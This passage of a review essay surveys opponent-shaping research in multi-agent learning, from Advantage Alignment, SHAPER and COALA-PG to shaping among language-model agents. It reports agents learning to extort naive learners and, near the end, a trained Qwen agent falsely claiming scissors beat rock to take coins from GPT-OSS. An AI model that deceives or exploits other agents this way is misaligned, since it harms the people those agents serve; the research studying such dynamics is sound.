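In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads towards tit-for-tat. Suppose both players start by choosing at random, so that each has an average payoff of −1.5. A player's advantage is then −0.5, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. This advantage averages +1 when the other player cooperates and −1 when the other player defects. When player 1 cooperates, its own advantage in the current round averages −0.5.

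With β = 1 and γ = 0.96, the modified advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 0.92 = +0.42 if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and −0.5 − 0.92 = −1.42 if it defected. Earlier rounds average out. Player 1 therefore learns to copy player 2's previous move. If β is below about 0.54, the immediate loss from cooperating outweighs the shaping term, and player 1 learns to defect whatever player 2 did.

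Duque and colleagues also prove that Advantage Alignment stays at any Nash equilibrium, unlike LOLA in the tandem game. But the proof relies on advantages averaged over the other player's actions, while the update uses advantages for particular pairs of actions, so the proof seems to hold only when the players don't randomise. For example, Chicken has an equilibrium in which both players swerve 99% of the time, whatever happened before. The update would make a player with memory swerve more often after its opponent had swerved, and so leave that equilibrium.

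A second theorem presents LOLA as a form of Advantage Alignment, but its proof expands (∇₁∇₂V₁) · ∇₂V₂, which is LookAhead's prediction term, not LOLA's shaping term. Applying the same steps to the shaping term also gives products of advantages, so the connection between LOLA and Advantage Alignment is probably real.

Duque and colleagues entered Advantage Alignment agents in a Coin Game league with trained LOQA, POLA and M-FOS agents. The Advantage Alignment agents performed about as well as LOQA, cooperated with each other, and resisted constant defection. All the agents in the league had finished training, so the results don't show whether any of these methods could exploit Advantage Alignment while it was learning.

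A harder test used Commons Harvest, in which seven agents gather apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the tested agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a selfishly trained baseline scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63 and the next best method 0.94.

That agent used a weight of β = 1 and guarded its bush by zapping intruders. With β = 2, the agents shared the apples more sustainably and earned more as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them. A designer who expects exploiters would therefore not choose the setting that produces the most cooperation among copies.

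Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, found another reason why Advantage Alignment leads to cooperation. True advantages average zero, but an agent estimates them with a network that predicts its returns. While the policy improves, these predictions lag behind the actual returns, so the estimated advantages are mostly positive. Their sum over past steps is therefore positive whatever the other players did, and the shaping term favours any action that helps those players. The effect is similar to giving the agent a share of the other players' rewards, and it fades as the predictions catch up.

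Some of the cooperation may therefore come from an estimation error rather than reciprocity. All the agents in the study's simulated economy of companies and investors used the same method, so the study doesn't show whether a selfish learner could exploit the early generosity. Researchers still use Advantage Alignment and have since adapted it to language models.

### SHAPER: one network with a longer memory

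The methods so far assume something about how the opponent learns or chooses actions. SHAPER, which Khan and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns from practice, as M-FOS does. A shaper must remember what has happened in the current episode so that it can reciprocate, and how the opponent has changed over many episodes so that it can steer the opponent's learning. M-FOS divides these two kinds of memory between two networks. SHAPER uses one recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new opponent arrives. It needs no access to the opponent's parameters or rewards, but it must practise against many new opponents.

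In a prisoner's dilemma with sampled play, SHAPER averaged −0.1 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and its opponent −2.3. SHAPER's and the learner's scores imply that the learner cooperated in practically every round, while SHAPER cooperated in about one in ten. A learner that still responded well to its own payoffs would have stopped cooperating. SHAPER may have made the learner so likely to cooperate that it rarely tried defecting.

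Khan and colleagues also tested SHAPER against an opponent that stops learning after two episodes. SHAPER detected the change and averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory across episodes. Stopping can protect an agent that has already learned tit-for-tat, but it can also leave an agent with a fixed policy that a shaper can exploit.

A larger game, "IPD in the Matrix", puts the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. The players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Shaping benefited both players in this game. SHAPER earned 22.4 against a naive learner, which earned 21.5, while two naive learners playing each other earned 5.6 each. Early on, SHAPER picked up most of the "defect" tokens itself, which left the learner to discover that cooperation was rewarded.

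Khan and colleagues then let three kinds of trained shaper play each other in this game. The table gives the row player's score. The Good Shepherd agent uses a single fixed policy.

| Own method | Against SHAPER | Against Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAPER** | 16.5 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| **Good Shepherd** | 20.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| **M-FOS** | 5.1 | 1.4 | 16.3 |

If designers could choose among these three agents, SHAPER and Good Shepherd, the simplest of the three, would be best replies to each other. Two M-FOS agents would also be in equilibrium. Nothing in the table suggests that designers would keep moving to more elaborate methods. However, all three agents had trained only against naive learners, and none updated its parameters during these matches. The scores might change considerably if each could prepare for the others.

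The same paper raises doubts about the Coin Game, which provides much of the evidence for POLA, Best Response Shaping and LOQA. The positions of players and coins often reveal who has just defected, so an agent can retaliate without remembering anything. A well-trained agent can also collect every coin before a beginner reaches it, which prevents the beginner from learning. A high score against a naive learner in this game may therefore reflect speed rather than shaping.

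### More than two players

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended LOLA and SHAPER to games with three, four and five players. They used versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, a tragedy of the commons, and Snowdrift, in which a single player can clear the road for everyone by shoveling.

The first experiments placed a single shaper among naive learners. With three players, SHAPER exploited the others in every game. SHAPER and LOLA both often raised total welfare above what naive learners achieved alone, and SHAPER usually raised it more. This improvement shrank as more learners joined, and in the larger games the shapers often did no better than the naive baseline. SHAPER performed worst in Stag Hunt and the tragedy of the commons, where cooperation is beneficial only if enough players take part.

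The number of players isn't the whole explanation. The commons needs three cooperators in both the four-player and the five-player version. Four players choosing at random would reach that number 31% of the time and five would reach it 50% of the time, so the larger game is easier in this respect. No game had more than five players, so the suggestion that shaping might fail in large groups is an extrapolation.

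Souly and colleagues also varied the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. Welfare fell when shapers became the majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In Snowdrift, additional shapers helped the group decide who would shovel. In the three-player commons, two shapers coordinated, one cooperating and the other defecting, but coordination failed with more players or more shapers.

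These shapers trained together as a fixed group and never played with shapers from other groups. Shapers from rival designers would probably coordinate less easily. Advantage Alignment's success with seven players in Commons Harvest has a similar limitation, because five of the seven were copies of the same agent.

### Reciprocators: changing the reward instead

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that LOQA had been shown to shape only other LOQA agents in self-play. They wanted an agent that could influence different kinds of learners during training without modelling how those learners learn or practising on them first. Their agent, the Reciprocator, uses an ordinary learning algorithm but receives an extra reward for returning favours and harms.

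It first estimates how much each action changed the other player's prospects. Write I₂₁ for the influence of player 2's action on player 1: the return player 1 can now expect, minus what it could have expected on average over the actions that player 2 might have taken. I₁₂ is the influence in the other direction. The Reciprocator, as player 1, keeps a running balance

B(t) = B(t − 1) + I₂₁(t) − I₁₂(t)

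and adds to its normal reward

B(t − 1) · I₁₂(t).

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma choose at random, so that cooperating has an influence of +1 and defecting −1. If the opponent cooperates and the Reciprocator defects, the balance rises from 0 to 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator's reward goes up by 2 if it cooperates and down by 2 if it defects. As in Advantage Alignment, the agent multiplies what it has received by what it is about to give. But a Reciprocator also counts its own past actions, so cooperating in return lowers the balance. It needs to see the other player's actions and rewards, but not its parameters.

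Zhou and colleagues ran a round robin with exact returns in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the row player's average return.

| Own learning rule | Against Reciprocator | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| **Naive** | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.88 |
| **LOLA** | −1.08 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.02 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.02 | −1.01 |

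M-FOS is still the best choice against every opponent, but the Reciprocator greatly reduces the reward for exploitation. A designer who switches from naive learning to M-FOS gains 1.33 per round against a naive learner but only 0.08 against a Reciprocator. Switching from the Reciprocator to M-FOS gains 0.05 against an opponent that uses M-FOS. With differences this small, training M-FOS might well not be worthwhile.

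The M-FOS agents in this experiment cooperated with LOLA, as did the ones Lu and colleagues trained with PPO. The version trained with a genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, and it might also do better against a Reciprocator.

In the Coin Game, Reciprocators cooperated with each other and led naive learners to collect more coins of their own colour. Zhou and colleagues did not run a full round robin there, partly because M-FOS would have needed too many practice episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma with sampled play, the Reciprocator sometimes began to exploit a naive opponent once the opponent had become predictably cooperative and the extra reward had faded. The opponent then defected more, the extra reward returned, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the extra reward by hand, and the round robin doesn't show whether a designer could earn more by lowering it.

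## From mutual extortion to cooperation, 2024 to 2026

Two M-FOS agents that have each learned to extort a naive learner end up cooperating when they train against each other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. An extortioner gives its opponent a reason to cooperate, so if both players are extortioners and keep learning, each pushes the other towards cooperation. On this account, an arms race between agents that try to exploit each other could leave both better off.

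### How two extortioners come to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues began with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, memory-one policies and exact gradients. They added 2 to the usual payoffs, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0. They trained a shaper to find a single policy that maximises its total return while a naive learner makes many updates against it. Shapers trained this way learned extortion, even when they started out always defecting. Their policies closely matched Press and Dyson's formula, while random policies did not.

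When two of these extortioners went on to train against each other, both became cooperative. The factor-3 policy from the first section illustrates why. It cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other defects, so two players using it defect forever once both have defected. Any learner facing this policy would then gain 3/7 on average by cooperating once, even if it went straight back to defecting. If the learner uses the same policy, it may also cooperate in return, and the exchange can go on for several rounds, which raises the expected gain to 7/8 without discounting. Against a player that always defects, cooperating once would lose 1.

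Neither player is shaping the other at this stage. Each is a naive learner facing an extortioner.

Shapers that trained only with other shapers never escaped mutual defection. They could not observe how an opponent's learning responds to their behaviour, so they had no incentive to start rewarding cooperation. Shapers that trained in a group that also contained naive learners learned to cooperate with each other. Training against the naive learners moved them from defection towards extortion, and training against other shapers then moved them towards cooperation.

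Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. When two agents always defect, neither's payoff depends on how it would respond to cooperation, because the other never cooperates. But naive learners occasionally cooperate, and rewarding them for it teaches them to cooperate more. An agent that always defects therefore gains by starting to reward cooperation, however small the share of naive learners. In the experiment, agents that began by defecting 99% of the time soon learned to shape naive learners, and learned to cooperate with each other somewhat later. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed group either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

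### LOLA with a longer look-ahead

Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain when LOLA agents cooperate. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. After one or two simulated steps, this learner still plays much like the real opponent, which is itself a shaper. The agent's training therefore resembles training against the mixed group, because it faces both a learner it can influence and an extortioner it gives in to. After 20 simulated steps, the learner plays very differently from the real opponent, and the agent learns only to extort the learner.

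Their experiments support this. Two LOLA-DiCE agents with exact gradients cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked 20 steps ahead. A new naive learner trained against one of the 20-step policies gave in to extortion, which shows that the two agents had been trying to extort each other rather than defecting unconditionally. Mixing the naive gradient back into the update, with 60% of the weight at 20 steps, improved their returns. So two designers who compete by lengthening their agents' look-ahead could both lose, even if neither moves to a higher order of opponent shaping.

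### COALA-PG

With exact gradients, the shaper could differentiate through the naive learner's updates. Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), a method for agents that learn from sampled play and can't see each other's parameters.

The naive learner now plays a batch of B games in parallel and updates its policy on the average of the batch before starting another. Like SHAPER, the shaper uses one recurrent network whose memory carries over between batches. The shaper changes its own weights only after the opponent has made many updates. Each action by the shaper changes the rest of the game in which it occurs and slightly changes the opponent's next update, which affects all B games from then on.

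COALA-PG follows the gradient

E[ Σ_b Σ_l ∇ log π(a_l^b | h_l^b) · (1/B) · (R_now^b + Σ_b′ R_later^b′) ].

Here a_l^b is the shaper's action at step l of the game in batch position b, and h_l^b is everything it has observed in that position, including in earlier games. R_now^b is its total reward from the rest of the current game, and R_later^b′ is its total reward in position b′ from all later games.

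The derivation treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment:

1. The probability of a whole history is a product. Some factors are the probabilities of the shaper's own actions, and the others describe the game, the opponent's actions and the opponent's updates.
2. Only the shaper's own action probabilities depend directly on its weights. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating removes all the other terms.
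3. The remaining term for each action is then weighted by the average return over the batch from that point on.
4. Until the opponent's next update, an action cannot affect the other games in the batch. Their rewards in the current episode cancel on average, which leaves the formula above.

COALA-PG uses the exact gradient of the shaper's total return, so sampled estimates of it are right on average. This gradient contains only first derivatives because the shaper observes which of its actions preceded favourable changes in the opponent, rather than differentiating the opponent's update. LOLA-DiCE assumes that the opponent takes a noiseless gradient step, while COALA-PG allows for the noise in a real learner's updates. But if LOLA-DiCE has an accurate model of the opponent, differentiating through that model gives more detailed information.

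The factor 1/B in front of R_now is the main difference from M-FOS. Suppose B is 16, and a cooperative move lowers the shaper's reward by 1 now but raises its later return by 0.1 in each of the 16 games. The move is worth making because it gains 0.6 overall, and COALA-PG gives it a weight of (−1 + 1.6)/16, or about +0.04. The M-FOS policy gradient averages the later gains over the batch but counts the immediate loss in full, which gives −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. A shaper that follows it learns to avoid the move, and this bias against shaping grows with the batch size.

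Like M-FOS, COALA-PG doesn't remove the infinite regress, because two shapers that play each other both ignore how the other's weights will change.

### Results with sampled play

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each game lasted 10 rounds, and a naive learner played 20 successive batches of 16 games. The shapers met naive learners 75% of the time and other shapers 25%, and had to work out from the play which kind they faced. Shapers that used COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. When shapers trained only against naive learners, they first made the learners cooperative, then exploited them towards the end of the 20 batches, when little future cooperation was left to lose.

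With the same network and the same mix of opponents, the M-FOS gradient led to mutual defection, as did an ordinary policy gradient that ignored the rest of the batch. COALA-PG also failed to produce cooperation when the mix contained no naive learners. Lu and colleagues had earlier succeeded with M-FOS in this game, but they used exact returns, so their success doesn't contradict these results.

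The larger test was CleanUp-lite, in which two players share a river and an orchard on a grid of five squares by four. Dirt collects in the river, and apples become less likely to grow as more of its squares get dirty. Once three are dirty, no apples grow. Picking an apple earns a player a reward of 1, but cleaning earns nothing directly, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the other. A player can also zap a nearby opponent, which usually freezes it for five steps.

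Over five training runs, COALA-PG shapers earned more than the M-FOS and batch-blind versions, against naive learners and against each other. They led naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning and to zap less. The naive learners still earned more than they did against the other shapers, because a cleaner river produces more apples. Two COALA-PG shapers divided the cleaning more evenly than pairs of the other shapers and zapped each other less.

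### Adaptation within a single game

The account so far relies on separate naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update rarely. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can fill both roles. A recurrent network remembers the current game, so it can change how it plays without changing its weights (in-context learning). Such an agent adapts to its opponent within a game as a naive learner does over many updates. Changes to its weights between games can also teach it to exploit the way others adapt.

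In their main experiment, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a memory-one policy with five randomly drawn probabilities. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the agent didn't know which kind of opponent it had. Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. The other, their own predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. To choose a move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds in this network and picks action a after history x with probability proportional to

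p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a)),

where p is the network's prediction of what the agent would do, Q is the simulated return and β is 0.01. Retraining the network on the resulting games makes the improved behaviour its new prediction. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then trained agents in stages to find out why:

1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random memory-one policies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and move to the best reply.
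2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With PPI the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, and with A2C about 1.25.
3. **Cooperation.** They trained two extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

The evidence for the later stages is uneven. The PPI extortioner took the larger share but earned less than 1, the reward each agent gets from mutual cooperation. Only the A2C extortioner earned more than 1. Its play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect it had found a complex weakness in the frozen agent instead of a regular extortion policy. In the third stage, pairs of A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

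Before training had finished, the agents in the main experiment tried to extort each other early in a game and then cooperated more. They mostly defected against memory-one policies that did not reciprocate. This suggests that the same process occurs when the stages run together.

### What happens without the mix

Weis and colleagues repeated the main experiment with two changes, tested separately. One removed the random policies, so that agents trained only against other learners. The other told each agent at the start of a game what it faced, by giving it either the memory-one policy's probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. Each change led to mutual defection, for both PPI and A2C, across ten training runs.

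The experiment with known identities is more informative than the one without random policies, because the agents still met the same variety of opponents. An agent that knows its opponent's identity can learn one way of playing against memory-one policies and another against learners. It no longer has to adapt to an unknown opponent during the game, so other learners have no adaptation to exploit, and the push towards cooperation never starts. The result without random policies is harder to interpret for PPI, because the network was also pretrained on random sequences of moves instead of the original games. But A2C, which had no pretraining, also ended in defection.

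Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Among random policies that react only to the agent's last move, one in eight reacts strongly enough to make cooperation the best reply. An agent that can't identify its opponent therefore has some reason to try cooperating early and to keep cooperating if the opponent reciprocates. Two agents with this habit might come to cooperate without extorting each other first. The staged experiments show that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation, but not that it accounts for all the cooperation in the mixed group.

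Weis and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, PPI training has at least one stable point, where small changes to an agent's network no longer improve its predictions of the games the agents play. This resembles the consistency that *COLA* sought, but neither guarantees a good outcome, since two agents that always defect can predict each other perfectly.

### Unequal learners

Most of these experiments pair agents with the same network, learning rule and payoffs. In one exception, Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent against an M-FOS agent, along with naive learners. The two agents averaged 0.850 and 0.853, close to the 1 that full cooperation would earn. M-FOS agents that trained with each other and with naive learners had ended in defection, so the better learning rule helped both agents and gave its user no advantage over the other.

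Meulemans and colleagues expect a different result against LOLA, with COALA-PG extorting it much as it extorts naive learners. They did not test this because they considered the experiment unfair. Only the shaper could practise, as in M-FOS's contest with LOLA.

The frozen agent in the second stage of Weis and colleagues' experiment was in a similar position. It adapted within each game, but only its opponent could learn from one game to the next, and the opponent learned to extort it. Mutual extortion turns into cooperation only if both sides can revise their policies in response to each other. An agent that adapts to whoever it meets but is no longer trained after deployment may therefore be vulnerable to extortion.

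Agents from the mixed group may have this weakness too. They trained to find the best reply to random memory-one policies, some of which are close to extortion. If such an agent played its best reply to the factor-3 extortioner, it would cooperate in every round and earn only a third as much as the extortioner. Weis and colleagues did not test their trained cooperators against a new exploiter.

The shapers of Meulemans and colleagues update less often than the naive learners they extort. This fits the earlier result on hosts and symbionts, where the slowly evolving side took most of the surplus. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) describes a related advantage for learners that respond less reliably to payoffs. In some games, their erratic play leads a more responsive opponent to settle on an equilibrium that favours the erratic learner. But slowness doesn't always help. In a simulation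 of commuters on the Amsterdam metro, *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) found that faster learners had a consistent advantage. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) found that the stable outcomes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including the exploitative ones, stayed the same when one of two ordinary learners was made up to 30 times faster.

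In a large population, unequal learning rates can produce cooperation without any shapers. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 naive learners that all played each other, using policies that react only to the other player's last move. When every learner had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, it moved towards a policy that nearly always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates about half the time after the other player defects.

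In both populations, the learners first stopped forgiving defection. In the population with varied learning rates, the slow learners stayed more willing to return cooperation, so once everyone had become unforgiving, enough learners still reciprocated to make cooperation profitable. The population approached the policy that Press and Dyson proposed for a treaty, in which each player fixes the other's payoff at the level of mutual cooperation. In 500 simulations of each kind, random disturbances pushed some learners away from this policy. The population with varied rates always returned to reliable reciprocity, and the one with equal rates never did.

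This supports the emphasis on mixed populations, but it also shows that a mix can help in ways other than extortion. Small random errors in learning had a similar effect in the population, but not in an isolated pair.

Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, paired two ordinary learners, one that remembered both players' last moves and one that remembered only its opponent's. Against a fixed opponent, the player with more memory eventually earned more. But when both players learned, only the one with less memory ever exploited the other, in runs from 10,000 random starting points.

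The player with more memory learned to forgive its opponent's defection after it had defected itself, and the opponent took advantage of this. Their policies then cycled around a point where the exploiter earned 2.5 and its victim earned 1, the same as for mutual defection. This exploitation happens only if the payoffs for one-sided defection add up to more than those for mutual cooperation and mutual defection combined. Fujimoto and Kaneko used 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 5 + 0 is more than 3 + 1. With the payoffs of Meulemans and Weis, the two sums are equal, and neither player would exploit the other. Fujimoto and Kaneko's players also weren't shapers, so a shaper might still gain from a longer memory.

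In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, two agents that stop defecting have one obvious outcome to agree on. Many other games have several cooperative outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a repeated game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. B gives the larger total and S gives more to the worse-off player, so either could reasonably be called the cooperative choice.

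Stastny and colleagues argue that methods which produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, including LOLA, fail in games like this when independently trained agents arrive at different conventions. They found that agents cooperated more when they could switch between conventions. An agent that will accept either convention does well with more kinds of partner, but a stubborn partner can hold out for the one it prefers. Mutual extortion may lead agents out of defection in such a game, but the account does not determine how they would divide the gains, and each designer would have a reason to build an agent that holds out longer than its partner.

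## Shaping among language model agents, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the small networks of the earlier experiments, language model agents start with habits learned from human text and can talk to each other, and both differences might affect shaping. People also deploy these agents to act on their behalf, so an arms race among the agents would have practical consequences. Two studies from 2025 trained language models with opponent-shaping methods, and both found that shaping can work, but neither pitted rival shapers against each other.

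### Three routes of influence

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and on the text in its prompt, so an opponent can influence it by three routes:

- **Within its context.** The model reads the opponent's moves and messages and responds to them. Its weights stay the same, and the influence ends with the conversation.
- **Through memory.** The model, or the software around it, writes notes that go into later prompts.
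- **Through later training.** A developer uses the interactions to update the model's weights.

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) treats rewriting the prompt as a form of learning, since the prompt helps determine the agent's policy. On that view, memory and later training both give the agent a learning rule that an opponent could steer. Later training more closely resembles the naive learner of earlier sections, and it may become common. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) describes a growing set of methods that update an agent's weights using its own experience.

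### ShapeLLM: exploiting a model that keeps training

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested the later-training route. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts SHAPER, whose recurrent network carries its memory from one episode to the next. Standard language models have no recurrent memory, so ShapeLLM puts the same information into the prompt as text. The shaper sees the moves of the last round and a running count of all earlier outcomes, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". Training goes as follows:

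1. The shaper and a naive learner, both versions of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, play 20 rounds in each of five parallel games. Each chooses its move by writing a single letter.
2. The naive learner, which sees only the rules and the previous round, updates its weights with PPO to raise its return.
3. The shaper keeps its weights and adds the new outcomes to its counts.
4. After five such episodes, the shaper updates its own weights to raise its total reward over all five.

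The table gives average rewards per round after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
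| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, these rewards imply that the opponent cooperated in almost every round and the shaper in about 3% of them. The opponent got less than the 1 that constant defection guarantees, and the shaper got more than the 3.67 that extortion allows with these payoffs. The shaper cooperated at first, then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. By then the opponent probably defected too rarely to discover that defection brought a higher reward. The same may have happened with SHAPER.

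The shaper won about 99.5% of rounds in matching pennies, which is possible only if the opponent's moves had become predictable. In Chicken, it soon stopped swerving and forced the opponent to swerve.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt could explain these results. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. This changed nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner got its preferred outcome in 80% of runs, but only because the letters labelling the moves happened to make its opponent inclined to swerve at first. With different letters, it lost every time. A ShapeLLM agent beat its opponents whichever letters were used.

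The last two rows of the table are about cooperation. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled for hunting hare, which is safer but has a lower payoff. With a shaper, both players hunted the stag in every run. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, where the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation was raised from 3 to 6, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate. The bonus makes cooperation the shaper's best reply to a cooperator, so this result doesn't show that a selfish shaper would do the same without it.

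These experiments suggest that the first step of an arms race benefits the designer who takes it. A designer who switches from naive learning to ShapeLLM gains 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, and the naive opponent loses 0.90. But the contest was uneven, because Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's settings for each game and opponent and kept the naive learner's close to the defaults. They also tested each shaper on the same opponent it had trained with. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's, and slower learners had an advantage in several of the earlier studies too.

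The naive learner also trained only on its games with the shaper. A deployed model would probably learn from many other interactions at the same time, which would dilute any one opponent's influence.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes the cooperative habits that might otherwise protect language models from the mutual defection that naive learners fall into. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games, with each model playing against itself and each side maximising only its own reward. All of the models ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and declined towards it.

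One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to talk. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. After sending one message each, the players simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the demands add up to more than ten, each player receives a share of the coins proportional to their demand. Players average 50 per round if they tell the truth and give every coin to the winning hand, and 27.5 if both always demand every coin. The trained agents told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

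Piche and colleagues then applied Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping opponents that have helped it and harming those that have harmed it. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and made two main changes to the method:

- **Comparing similar games.** Advantage Alignment normally uses a second network to predict returns, but such predictions are unreliable in language model training. Piche and colleagues instead ran several games with the same random events, such as the same hands, and compared each game's return with the average of the others.
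- **Playing earlier versions.** In half of the games, the agent's opponent was an older version of itself.

The first change removes the lagging return predictions that caused some of the early generosity in Duque and colleagues' simulated economy, and it makes the advantages average zero across each group of games. Prediction error therefore can't explain the cooperation here. The older opponents can't explain it either, because agents trained with them but without the shaping term still became greedy.

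In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something like tit-for-tat and got an average reward of 2.96 against themselves, where full cooperation gives 3. The next table shows the row player's average reward in Trust-and-Split after training. "Summed reward" means ordinary training in which each agent maximises the two players' total reward.

| Own training | Against ordinary | Against Advantage Alignment | Against summed reward |
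|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 27.5 | 30.0 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| **Summed reward** | 17.5 | 37.1 | 49.9 |

Suppose two designers each choose one of these agents. If both use Advantage Alignment, neither has a reason to change, since switching to ordinary training would reduce that designer's reward by 11.6. But when both use ordinary training, the first to adopt Advantage Alignment loses 1.3, so designers have a reason to adopt it only if they expect others to do the same. Agents that maximise the total reward do best as a pair, yet a designer can gain 0.7 by replacing one with a greedy agent, which reduces the other player's reward by 32.4. The table includes no agent built to exploit Advantage Alignment, so it doesn't show whether designers would go on to adopt one.

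The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, which implies that the other six averaged about 46. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The only Advantage Alignment opponent each agent in the table faced was a copy of itself, so agents from separate designers might cooperate less.

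### Opponents trained to exploit the result

Piche and colleagues next froze their Advantage Alignment agents and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new Qwen agents against them in Trust-and-Split. Across eight runs, the new agents learned to cooperate. Here a fixed policy shapes a learner's weights, much as Press and Dyson's extortioner does, but towards a fairer division.

The test supports the claim that the trained agents are hard to exploit, but the exploiters learned only by policy gradient, and M-FOS had also failed to exploit LOLA when it used that method. As in the earlier Coin Game league, the Advantage Alignment agents faced these opponents only after their own training had ended.

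Two off-the-shelf models did much worse. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger OpenAI model with fixed weights, which they ran at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-OSS. When the Qwen agent held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, the Qwen agent would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted such claims. In the published example, GPT-OSS's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its opponent was lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

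Here the other side influenced GPT-OSS through its context. GPT-OSS learned nothing lasting from being deceived, and only the other side learned across games, so this is closer to finding a flaw in a fixed policy than to shaping how an opponent learns.

### Steering an opponent within a conversation

A language model might also shape an opponent without any special training, if it can infer during play how its moves affect the opponent's next moves. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies and found that the models responded to an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds.

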